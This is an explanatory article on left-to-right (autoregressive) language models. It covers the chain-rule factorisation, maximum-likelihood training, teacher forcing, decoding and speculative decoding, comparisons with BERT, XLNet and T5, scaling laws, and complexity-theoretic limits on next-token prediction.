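# Left-to-right language models: why next-token prediction became standard, and its limits for planning and controlled generation

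## What does it mean to model text from left to right?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Nearly all large language models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, work in reading order, using the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next piece. To write, the model picks one piece, adds it to the text and repeats. Researchers call such models left-to-right or autoregressive. "Left to right" here means first to last, even for Arabic, which is written from right to left. Critics have blamed this method for many failings, from poor planning to false statements. Whether they are right depends on which part of the method they blame, and the parts are easy to confuse.

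### Tokens and the chain rule

The pieces are called tokens, and most are words or parts of words. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (Williamson, 2026) splits the sentence "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens. "Tickled" becomes "tick" and "led", and "echidna" becomes "ech", "id" and "na". Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, and the tokens in web text average 4.79 characters, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025).

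Given a stretch of text, the model produces one probability for each token in the vocabulary, and these add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

The chain rule of probability turns these next-token probabilities into a probability for a whole text. For a text of n tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ:

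P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". This is the left-to-right factorisation. It holds exactly for any probability distribution over sequences, so it assumes nothing about language or how people write.

Nor does it single out one direction. Take a miniature language with only four possible texts:

| | tea | soup |
|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.3 | 0.3 |
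| cold | 0.4 | 0 |

Going left to right, the first word is "hot" with probability 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. After "hot", "tea" and "soup" are equally likely, so "hot tea" has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Going right to left, the last word is "tea" with probability 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. Given "tea", the word before it is "hot" with probability 3/7, so "hot tea" again has probability 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3. The order is a choice, because the chain rule holds for every order in which the tokens can be predicted. A text of n tokens has n! such orders (n × (n−1) × … × 1).

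The order does change how the uncertainty is spread over the steps. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, as the average of −log₂ of the probabilities. In the miniature language, the first word has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and the second adds 0.60 on average once the first is known. In reverse order, the two steps have 0.88 and 0.69 bits. The total is 1.57 bits in both directions when the probabilities are the true ones, but a network has to learn them from examples, and one direction may be easier to learn.

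### What training minimises

Training adjusts the parameters of the network, which are the numbers that determine its output, usually written θ. At each position in a training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. If "So long and thanks for" continues with "all", the toy model above incurs −log₂ 0.44, or 1.18 bits. Had the true continuation been "that", the loss would have been 3.64 bits. The loss for the whole text is the sum:

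L(θ) = − Σᵢ log P_θ(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

An algorithm called gradient descent then nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of text.

The sum of the log probabilities of the tokens is the log of their product, which by the chain rule is the probability of the whole text. So L(θ) is −log of the probability that the model assigns to the entire training text. Minimizing it means finding the parameters that make the training text most probable, which is the definition of maximum likelihood. Next-token prediction therefore fits a distribution over whole texts, although each term in the sum concerns a single token.

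The same quantity has a third reading. Let P be the distribution that the texts come from and Q the model's distribution. The average loss over texts drawn from P, known as the cross-entropy, splits into two parts:

average loss = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q), where KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

H(P) is the entropy of the texts themselves, and no change to the model can affect it. Training can reduce only the other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from data to model. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. (Strictly, training works on a finite sample, so it minimises the divergence from that sample. Whether the fit carries over to new text is a separate matter.)

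If a model of the miniature language gives each of the four phrases a probability of 0.25, its average loss is 2 bits. The language's entropy is 1.57 bits, so the divergence is 0.43 bits. Nearly all of it comes from giving a quarter of the probability to "cold soup", which never occurs. A model that gave zero probability to "hot soup" would have an infinite loss, because "hot soup" does occur. Maximum likelihood therefore penalizes a model without limit for ruling out phrases that people write, but only to a limited extent for allowing phrases that they don't.

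Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which equals P(x₁, …, xₙ)^(−1/n). A model that spreads its probability evenly over k tokens at every step has a perplexity of k, so we can think of perplexity as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing from. In the miniature language, the uniform model has a perplexity of 2 per word, and a perfect model has 1.72. Even a perfect model does not reach 1, because writers have real choices. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing perplexities across models that cut text into tokens differently, because perplexity depends on the token count. Scheibner and colleagues therefore converted their results to characters before comparing four models.

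### Teacher forcing and autoregressive sampling

During training, the model predicts each token from the true tokens before it. If it rates "the" as the most likely token after "So long and thanks for" but the text has "all", the training procedure records the loss and discards the guess, and the model makes its next prediction from "So long and thanks for all". This is called teacher forcing, and it follows directly from the loss, in which every term is conditional on the tokens that really came before. Because the whole text is available from the start, a transformer, the type of network in nearly all current models, can compute its predictions for every position in parallel.

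When the model generates text, there is no true text to supply, so the program uses autoregressive sampling. It draws a token from the model's distribution, appends it to the input, and repeats with the new distribution until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. These steps have to run one after another, which is why, as Williamson notes, output tokens typically cost more than input tokens.

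During training, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens of a human text, but during sampling it predicts from tokens it has generated itself. This difference would not matter if the model's probabilities were exactly right, because sampling would then produce each text as often as it occurs in the data. Real models are only approximately right, and sampling can produce openings unlike anything in their training text.

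Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that much criticism of language models conflates the two procedures. The complaint that small errors accumulate during generation assumes that training has produced an accurate next-token predictor. They argue that on some tasks, teacher forcing may never produce one. A program that checks the output and backtracks could help with accumulated errors without fixing a predictor that training left inaccurate.

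### Five things that share a name

The confusion goes further than training and sampling. A complaint about "next-token prediction" or "autoregressive models" may concern any of five parts of the system:

| Part | What it determines | A change to this part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Factorisation | which other tokens each probability depends on | predict from last token to first |
| Training objective | which parameters count as good | predict several future tokens from each prefix |
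| Decoding procedure | how probabilities become a text | always take the most probable token |
| Network architecture | how the program computes the probabilities | replace the transformer with a recurrent network |
| Post-training | how training continues after the first pass on general text | reward correct answers |

The miniature language shows how easily a fault in decoding can be mistaken for a fault in the model or the factorisation. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Working left to right, it starts with "hot", which has probability 0.6, and ends with a phrase of probability 0.3. It misses the most probable phrase, "cold tea", which has probability 0.4. The model's probabilities and the factorisation are both correct here. The error occurs because greedy decoding selects the first word by its own probability, regardless of what could follow.

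Practical systems rarely decode greedily, because the result tends to be generic and repetitive. Plain sampling picks an odd token fairly often, because each one is improbable but there are so many of them. A common compromise is to divide the network's raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and cuts that of "that" from 0.08 to 0.02. Text written at that setting no longer follows the distribution the model learned, so its blandness or errors are not straightforward evidence about the training.

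Modeling text from left to right also doesn't depend on a particular network architecture. Jurafsky and Martin explain training and decoding while treating the network as a black box that takes in tokens and outputs a distribution over the next token. Bachmann and Nagarajan found a failure of teacher forcing in both transformers and Mamba, which has a quite different design, so the transformer architecture is unlikely to be the cause.

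Critics most often leave out post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Pretraining fits the model to an enormous body of general text, and Williamson compares the result to a slightly lossy compression of the internet, including its insults and gibberish. Developers then usually train the model on instructions paired with good responses, using the same next-token loss. After that, they train it with preferences or rewards. For example, people mark one of two responses as better, and training makes that response more likely. The model still produces one token at a time from left to right, but its probabilities no longer estimate what would come next on a web page. The claim that it "only predicts the next word of the internet" therefore describes the pretrained model better than the one people use.

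The later sections attribute each difficulty to one of these five parts, as far as the evidence allows. This matters in practice because a new decoding procedure can work with an existing model, while a new training objective requires training the model again.

### From Shannon's guessing game to neural networks

The factorisation is much older than the networks that now use it. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Claude Shannon (1948) treated written English as a source that emits one symbol after another, with probabilities that depend on the preceding symbols. To produce samples by hand, he opened a book at random and noted a letter, read on from another page until that letter appeared, wrote down the letter after it, and repeated the process with the new letter. Doing the same with words gave him "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". This is autoregressive sampling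 in which each word depends only on the one before it. He went no further because the labour "becomes enormous at the next stage".

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon had a person guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and gave the right answer after each miss, much as in teacher forcing. In one passage, the person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly. With 100 preceding letters, the first guess was right 80 times in 100, and from the full record of guesses Shannon estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. These figures are uncertain because the experiment had a single subject, as *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) points out. Shannon also tested guessing from right to left. The task felt much harder, but the number of correct first guesses fell only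 from 70 in 101 to 66, and he noted that the entropy of a block of letters is the same in both directions.

For decades afterwards, the method used in practice was the n-gram model, which keeps only the last n−1 words of the context and estimates the next word's probability from counts. This shortcut was necessary because a full table for ten consecutive words from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need about 10⁵⁰ entries, and even very short sequences may never have occurred. Williamson, for example, reports that Google found no page containing "tickled an echidna". When a count was missing, the model used a shorter context.

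Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, kept the product of next-word probabilities and the maximum-likelihood training but replaced the table with a neural network. The network represents each word as a list of learned numbers, and words used in similar ways have similar lists. After training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom", it can therefore give a reasonable probability to "A dog was running in a room". On the Brown corpus, about a million words of varied English, their best system averaged the network's predictions with those of a three-word n-gram model and reached a perplexity of 252, against 312 for the best pure n-gram model. The gap was narrower on a larger collection of Associated Press news, at 109 against 117. Five passes through that collection's 14 million training words took about three weeks on 40 processors.

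On the news text, that network used the five preceding words. Prediction can improve much further with a longer context. Scheibner and colleagues found that modern transformers keep getting better at predicting web text as the context grows to around 10,000 characters.

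## Why did left-to-right prediction become the standard?

Transformers don't have to predict from left to right. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers also trained them to fill in blanks, restore damaged passages and predict tokens in shuffled orders. On many tests these models beat left-to-right ones of similar size, yet left-to-right prediction became the standard. Dieleman (2026), a research scientist at Google DeepMind, writes in *Continuous diffusion language models* that modern language models are "by and large" autoregressive. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (2025) describes "virtually all" large language models the same way. Even *Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an experimental study of a rival method, treats autoregressive models as the dominant approach. All three describe the field as a whole, so they are better evidence about 2026 models in general than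 about any particular commercial model.

### The cost of turning scores into probabilities

A neural network outputs scores, which can be any numbers. To turn scores into probabilities, a program takes the exponential of each one and divides it by the sum of the exponentials for all the alternatives. That sum is called the normalizer, Z. If s(v) is the score of token v after a given prefix, then

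P(v | prefix) = exp(s(v)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(s(v′)) over all V tokens in the vocabulary

A text of T tokens needs T of these sums, or V × T terms in total. An energy-based model instead gives a single score to the whole text. Turning that score into a probability would require summing over all V^T possible texts of the same length.

| Vocabulary (V) | Length (T) | Terms when normalizing each token | Terms when normalizing whole texts |
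|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 64 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 1,048,576 |
| 100,278 | 20 | 2,005,560 | about 10¹⁰⁰ |

The last row uses the vocabulary of OLMo 2 1B and a text about one sentence long. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026) compares the two methods to paying off a debt in installments and paying it off in one impossible lump sum.

The difference matters most in training, because maximum likelihood needs the probability of each training text, and the normalizer changes whenever the parameters do. A left-to-right model can compute the exact loss with one manageable sum per token, whereas an energy-based model needs an approximation or a different training objective. But a model that predicted right to left, or in any other fixed order, could also compute the exact loss this way. This advantage is therefore why developers predict one token at a time, but not why they start at the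 beginning.

### Training on every position at once

A transformer builds its representation of each position by taking a weighted average over other positions. If xⱼ is the input at position j, the output at position i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

The causal mask sets wᵢⱼ to zero whenever j is greater than i, so no position can draw on later ones. This restriction lets teacher forcing run on every position in parallel. In "So long and thanks for all", the output at "for" cannot depend on "all", so it can serve as a prediction of that word even though the word is already in the input. One pass through a text of 1,024 tokens yields 1,024 predictions. A recurrent network has to work through the text in sequence because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

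Without the causal mask, the network could copy the answer from its input. BERT, Google's masked model of 2018, avoids this by hiding 15% of the tokens and predicting only those. The other 85% provide context but no direct training signal. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) calculated the share of tokens each objective trained on in their experiments, which used sequences of 626 tokens. Next-token prediction trained on all of them. Splitting each sequence at a random point and predicting only the second part trained on 50% on average, and restoring masked spans trained on 18%.

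These shares overstate the practical advantage. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, found that masked training converged only slightly more slowly than left-to-right training, and that its accuracy on a language-understanding task was higher almost from the start. The network may learn more from a prediction that uses the text on both sides of a gap than from one that uses only the text on the left.

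### Generation is cheap per step but slow overall

The causal mask also saves work during generation. At each layer, a transformer computes three lists of numbers for every position, called the query, the key and the value. It compares a position's query with the keys to get a set of weights, then uses them to average the values. Since earlier positions cannot use later ones, their keys and values stay the same when the text grows. The program can store them and process only the new token, a technique called key-value caching.

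Without a cache, the network would write 1,000 tokens by processing one position, then two, and so on up to 1,000, for a total of 500,500 positions. The cache reduces this to 1,000 because the network processes each position only once. Steps still get slower as the text grows, since each new query must be compared with all the stored keys. If earlier positions could use later ones, each new token would change the earlier representations and make the stored values out of date.

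The cache takes up memory. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers, and each layer stores a key and a value of 12,288 numbers each for every token. At two bytes per number, the cache takes up 4.7 megabytes per token, or 9.7 gigabytes for 2,048 tokens, the longest text the model can handle.

The larger drawback is that sampling is sequential, so the waiting time grows with the length of the output, as *Diffusion Language Models* points out. *RecycleGPT* (2023) describes how each step also uses the hardware poorly, because memory traffic limits the speed. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the processors must read all of them to produce one token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate that the processors then do only about two arithmetic operations per parameter. Serving many users together lets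 them share each read, but it doesn't make any single reply arrive sooner.

Speculative decoding reduces the wait. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, using the same parallelism as in training. Let q(x) be the small model's probability for a drafted token x, and p(x) the large model's. The program accepts x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If it rejects x, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

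Here is how this works for the word after "So long and thanks for", with the probabilities from the earlier four-word example as p and an invented draft model as q:

| Word | Large model, p | Draft model, q | Drafted and accepted | Added as replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
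| that | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |

The program accepts the draft 82% of the time, and the replacements supply exactly the missing probability. In general, min(p, q) + max(0, p − q) = p, so the output follows the large model's distribution whatever the draft model proposes. A poor draft model slows generation but does not change the quality of the text. The method does more arithmetic in total, but the processors had spare capacity.

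### From task-specific models to prompts

These advantages did not make left-to-right prediction the standard at first, because the early transformer models were not mainly for writing. In 2018 OpenAI trained the first GPT to predict the next token in a collection of books containing about 800 million words. It then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on labeled examples) for each task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The causal mask is a handicap for such tasks because it prevents the representation of a word from using the words after it.

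BERT removed that handicap by predicting hidden tokens from the words on both sides. Devlin and colleagues also trained it to tell whether one passage really followed another. The smaller version of BERT was the same size as GPT and averaged 79.6 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, against 75.1 for GPT.

BERT had also trained on about four times as much text, so Devlin and colleagues made the comparison fairer by training a left-to-right model and a masked model on the same data, both without the passage-matching task. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, the masked model scored 83.9% and the left-to-right model 82.1%. On finding the answer to a question in a passage, the masked model scored 87.9 and the left-to-right model 77.8 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. Adding a small two-way network to the left-to-right model raised its question-answering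 score to 84.9. By late 2019, objectives like BERT's had become standard for pretraining, according to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019).

BERT was poorly suited to generating text, however. *XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) illustrates one reason with the sentence "New York is a city". If both "New" and "York" are hidden, BERT's objective predicts each from "is a city" alone, as if the two were independent. A model trained this way can learn that "New" and "York" are each likely without learning that they belong together. A model that uses the chain rule avoids this problem by predicting "York" given "New".

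XLNet went back to the chain rule but predicted the tokens of each training text in a random order, while keeping track of their real positions in the sentence. Over many orders, every token could serve as context for every other. Trained on the same data as BERT, the large version of XLNet scored 77.4% on RACE, a reading-comprehension test, compared with 75.1% for the best of three BERT variants.

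Part of XLNet's advantage came from a better network. In a smaller version, moving a BERT-style objective to the new network raised the score on a question-answering test from 76.3 to 79.6, and predicting in random orders raised it to 81.3. But training on random orders converged so slowly that Yang and colleagues predicted only about the last sixth of the tokens in each order. This lost most of the training signal that ordinary next-token training gets from predicting every token.

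Google's T5, also from 2019, treated every task as turning one text into another. Unlike GPT, it was pretrained to fill in short spans removed from a passage. For example, placeholders might replace "for inviting" and "last" in "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week", and the model would have to write the missing words. T5 also has an encoder that reads the input in both directions, which GPT lacks, but its decoder writes the output from left to right, as GPT does.

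Meanwhile, OpenAI had kept using next-token prediction. Its 2019 paper on GPT-2, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, proposed that a model could learn tasks from examples that occur naturally in text. For instance, it could learn to translate from web pages that give an English sentence and then its French translation. The results were weak at first. GPT-2 correctly answered only 4% of the questions in one test of factual knowledge.

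Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tried the same idea with GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. They described each task in the prompt, usually with 10 to 100 worked examples, and had the model continue the text without changing its parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with many. The last score beat the best fine-tuned models that, like GPT-3, answered without looking anything up.

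Prompting changed what developers needed from a model. Developers using BERT had to collect labeled data and fine-tune a separate copy of the network for each task. With GPT-3, they could specify the task in the prompt and use one set of parameters to translate, summarize and answer questions. Classification works the same way, since a program can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as continuations. In each case the model continues a prefix, which is what next-token prediction trains it to do. Reading order suits prompting better than the reverse order because the request comes before the answer.

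Brown and colleagues chose an autoregressive model for GPT-3 because it made both sampling and computing probabilities straightforward. But they suspected that processing text in only one direction explained some of GPT-3's poor results, such as on deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. They thought a bidirectional model of the same size would probably have done better after fine-tuning.

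### Testing the alternatives at equal cost

GPT-3 was so much larger than its rivals that researchers could not tell from its success which method was best. To compare methods more fairly, Wang and colleagues trained six models with similar amounts of computation. The team belonged to BigScience, an international research project that was choosing a design for a model with 176 billion parameters.

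The comparison covered three architectures. A causal decoder, like GPT, uses the causal mask throughout. A non-causal decoder reads the prompt in both directions and then writes from left to right. An encoder-decoder, like T5, uses separate networks for reading and writing. The researchers trained each architecture in two ways: to predict the next token and to restore masked spans. Next-token prediction began after a random prefix for the two architectures that read in both directions. The decoders had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders had 11 billion, which kept computation similar because each token passes through only half of an encoder-decoder. They trained every model on 168 billion tokens of web text.

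Before any further training, the causal decoder did best. Among models trained on next-token prediction, it averaged 44.2% on a broad set of tests where guessing would score about 33%, compared with 43.5% for the non-causal decoder and 39.9% for the encoder-decoder. Halfway through pretraining, the best masked model scored 37.8%, compared with 42.4% for the causal decoder.

The researchers then fine-tuned all six models on 13 billion tokens of varied tasks written as prompts, and tested them on mostly new tasks. The second set of tests below averages over many wordings of each prompt, and guessing would score about 42%.

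| Architecture | Pretraining task | Broad tests (%) | Tests with varied wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder | next token | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Causal decoder | masked spans | 47.1 | 50.3 |
| Non-causal decoder | next token | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| Non-causal decoder | masked spans | 51.0 | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder | next token | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Encoder-decoder | masked spans | 51.3 | 60.6 |

The encoder-decoder trained on masked spans scored highest, by a small margin on the broad tests and by 9.2 points over the GPT-style model on the others. This is relevant to current models because nearly all of them are trained further on instructions before release. If the advantage held for today's systems, the standard approach would be the wrong choice for some uses.

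The tests mostly asked models to choose among given answers, and Wang and colleagues caution that the winning model may not suit open-ended writing. They also found a compromise that took little extra computation. After ordinary next-token pretraining, they removed the causal mask from the prompt and trained the model on masked spans for another 51 billion tokens. After fine-tuning, it scored 52.3% on the broad tests and 54.9% on the others, compared with 51.3% and 52.1% for a model trained on the same number of extra tokens with next-token prediction. Developers could therefore start with a left-to-right model and adapt it later, whereas an attempt to turn an encoder-decoder into a left-to-right model did worse than training one from scratch. BigScience chose a causal decoder for its final model, BLOOM.

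*Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from Google DeepMind, points the same way. The researchers trained both kinds of model, at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters, on 1.6 trillion tokens. For most computing budgets, the decoder-only models predicted text better after pretraining. After fine-tuning on more than 1,800 tasks, the encoder-decoders matched or slightly beat them on average and ran faster, even though their pretraining had scored them on only half as many tokens because half of each text served as input. The decoder-only models also improved considerably when the researchers let them read the prompt in both directions during fine-tuning. These results suggest that the causal mask is efficient for pretraining but makes it harder for a model to understand a prompt.

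### What scaling laws added

In 2020 developers gained another reason to favor next-token prediction: they could forecast how much a larger model would improve. Kaplan and colleagues trained many transformers, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that the loss followed simple power laws. When neither data nor training time was the limit, the loss for a model with N parameters was about

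L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameters therefore cut the loss by about 5%. Similar laws held for the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computation, with an exponent of 0.050. Ten times as much computation cut the loss by about 11%. Each gain was modest, but the trends spanned more than six orders of magnitude and showed no sign of leveling off.

The formula let researchers estimate how much a larger model would improve, which had previously been a guess. GPT-3 has about 117 times as many parameters as the largest model in the study, and the formula predicts a loss about 30% lower, provided there is enough data. Brown and colleagues cited the smooth trend as a reason to expect that learning from examples in the prompt would also improve with size. For ten times the computation, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about 5.4 times as large but only 1.9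 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links this advice to the development of very large models such as GPT-3. DeepMind's later work on its Chinchilla model shifted the recommended balance toward more data but did not overturn the finding that loss falls predictably.

Scaling laws made left-to-right models a safer investment, but did not show that they were better than the alternatives. Nearly all of Kaplan and colleagues' experiments used next-token prediction, so the results could not show how it compared with other objectives. Zhang and colleagues later found that the loss of encoder-decoders fell at a similar rate. A lower loss also does not guarantee a more useful model. Zhang and colleagues' encoder-decoder with 8 billion parameters predicted text about as well as a decoder-only model with 4 billion, but before fine-tuning it was much worse at learning from examples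 in a prompt.

### Was it merit or lock-in?

A method can also become standard because it suits the equipment and software that people already have. Sara Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) makes this case for AI research in general. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), which draws on researchers' accounts, describes a similar "software lottery" in language research, where people who adopt the same tools come to favor the methods those tools make easy.

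Left-to-right models only partly fit this explanation. They train very efficiently on modern chips because the causal mask lets them process a whole text in parallel. But the same chips are poorly suited to generating text with them, which is why developers needed speculative decoding.

BERT's history is harder to reconcile with lock-in. In 2021, the year after GPT-3 appeared, 46.7% of the papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, cited BERT. Papers can cite BERT without using it, but no earlier method had dominated the field to that extent. If shared tools and habits had been decisive, masked models like BERT should have kept their lead. Instead, developers moved to left-to-right models because a single one could handle many tasks without retraining.

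Lock-in is a more convincing explanation for why encoder-decoders nearly disappeared. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shift mostly to the success of the GPT models rather than to any limitation of the older design, and their results after fine-tuning support this view. Developers may have lost a better way to read prompts. But encoder-decoders also write from left to right, so their decline is little evidence of whether another order of writing would have worked as well.

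It is hard to tell how much of left-to-right prediction's lead over methods that abandon it comes from merit and how much from lock-in. Diffusion models, for example, refine a whole text over several steps. Dieleman suggests, while calling the idea speculative, that ChatGPT's success shifted research on these models from their theoretical advantages to matching the performance of large left-to-right models. That was a demanding target for a young method, since left-to-right models already had years of work behind their training recipes and their software for fast generation. A fair test would give both methods similar computing budgets and engineering effort, but the effort is much harder to equalize.

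## Can a left-to-right model represent every kind of text?

The chain rule breaks any distribution over texts into next-token probabilities that reproduce it exactly. But those probabilities can require far more computation than a network can perform, even when the texts are easy to produce and check.

### Easy to write, hard to predict

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) illustrates the problem with sentences like "The prime factors of 8051 are 83 × 97". A program that can work in any order can pick two primes at random, multiply them and print the sentence. A left-to-right model has to write 8051 first, then factor it to continue correctly. Trying each prime in turn takes 23 divisions for this number, but about 10¹⁴⁷ for a product of two 150-digit primes. Better methods exist, but much of cryptography relies on the assumption that none is efficient.

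Computer scientists call a method efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n. For an input of length 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Cao and Vempala assume that any efficient method factors a product of two random primes at most 1% of the time, once the product is long enough. Under this assumption, every left-to-right model with efficient next-token predictions produces texts whose distribution, for long enough numbers, is at a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from the true one. A distance of 1 would mean that the two distributions do not overlap.

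The difficulty comes from combining this order with limited computation. A model that wrote the same sentence from right to left would reach the factors first and could multiply them to get the product. People also often write things down in a different order from the one they worked in. A teacher who sets a factoring exercise may well choose the factors first, though the finished worksheet doesn't show that order.

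### A proof from satisfiability

The factoring example depends on one particular problem being hard. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, reached a similar conclusion from a more general assumption. They used satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. One of their formulas is

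(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄)

The assignment 1101, which makes A₃ false and the other variables true, satisfies the formula. Checking one assignment is quick, but a formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments.

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. SAT is NP-complete, which means that an efficient method for SAT would give an efficient method for every problem in NP, and would therefore make factoring easy.

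Lin and colleagues considered texts that consist of a formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it, with all satisfying assignments equally likely. The formula above has 11 satisfying assignments, all eight with A₁ true and three with A₁ false. After the formula, a correct model must therefore give "1" a probability of 8/11 and "0" a probability of 3/11. Computing these probabilities in general requires counting the solutions that start with each value.

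A short construction shows how hard that is. Take any formula φ with n variables, add a new variable B, and form

φ′ = (not B) or φ

Let B come first in the assignment. If B is false, φ′ is true whatever the other values are, which gives 2ⁿ solutions. If B is true, φ itself has to be true, which gives N more solutions, where N is the number of solutions of φ. So the correct probability of "1" after φ′ is

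P(1 | φ′) = N / (2ⁿ + N)

This is above zero exactly when φ has a solution. A model that computed it efficiently would solve SAT efficiently.

This result depends on distinguishing extremely small probabilities from zero. If φ has 100 variables and a single solution, the probability is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and rounding it to zero would have no noticeable effect. Real networks also never output exactly zero. Lin and colleagues therefore proved stronger versions. For some distributions that are easy to score, it is hard even to estimate the nonzero next-token probabilities to within a constant factor, and random guessing along the way does not help. They also showed that a model that never outputs zero must sometimes rank an impossible text at least as high as a possible one of comparable length, which would be a problem for anyone using the model to choose among candidate answers.

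### How safe is the assumption?

Unlike an ordinary program, a trained network has parameters that can store the results of extensive earlier computation. Assuming only that P ≠ NP doesn't rule out that training might have done the hard work in advance. The class P/poly allows for this. It contains the problems that a polynomial-time program can solve with the help of an extra string of "advice". The advice can be arbitrarily difficult to find, but it must be the same for all inputs of a given length, and its size can grow only polynomially with that length.

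The proof treats the model's parameters as the advice and assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly. If that assumption holds, no amount of data or training time will produce a left-to-right model of moderate size that handles these texts at every length.

Most theorists believe the assumption, partly because if it were false, a hierarchy of complexity classes that they think are distinct would collapse. But nobody has proved it. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, because P/poly contains P. Whether P ≠ NP was still an open question on November 24, 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow. The post discusses Anthropic's proof of an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, which concerns computations built from additions and multiplications. Fortnow explains that this result does not imply even a weaker statement than the one Lin and colleagues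 need.

Another recent result did make SAT easier than most researchers had expected. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a version of SAT with three variables or negated variables in each clause, takes time 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as a polynomial multiplied by

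2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, but the total still outgrows every polynomial, so Lin and colleagues' argument still holds. The algorithm also counts solutions, and a left-to-right model needs those counts to compute its next-token probabilities. Correct predictions for formulas of this kind therefore require less than exponential computation in principle. The algorithm makes no difference in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the version with the best bound amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes any input that fits in a computer.

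The proof's larger weakness is that it only covers texts that grow without limit. For any fixed length, a big enough model can represent any distribution by storing the answers, so the theorem does not give a length at which today's models must fail. The proof also concerns the hardest formulas, and many formulas are easy. Lin and colleagues leave open whether left-to-right models cannot represent most kinds of text that are easy to check, or only a few contrived ones.

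### Three properties and what each costs

Lin and colleagues describe choosing a model as a compromise between three desirable properties. Compact parameters grow only polynomially with the length of the text. Efficient scoring means a program can quickly compute a finished text's probability, or a score proportional to it. Efficient sampling means it can quickly generate texts from the model's distribution. Ordinary left-to-right models have all three properties, and each alternative below gives up one to represent more kinds of text.

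| Model family | Compact parameters | Efficient scoring | Efficient sampling | Sets of texts it can single out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | yes | yes | yes | some sets in P, but not all |
| Energy-based | yes | yes | no | every set in P, but no NP-complete set |
| Left-to-right with hidden text | yes | no | yes | every set in NP |
| Lookup table | no | yes | yes | any set |

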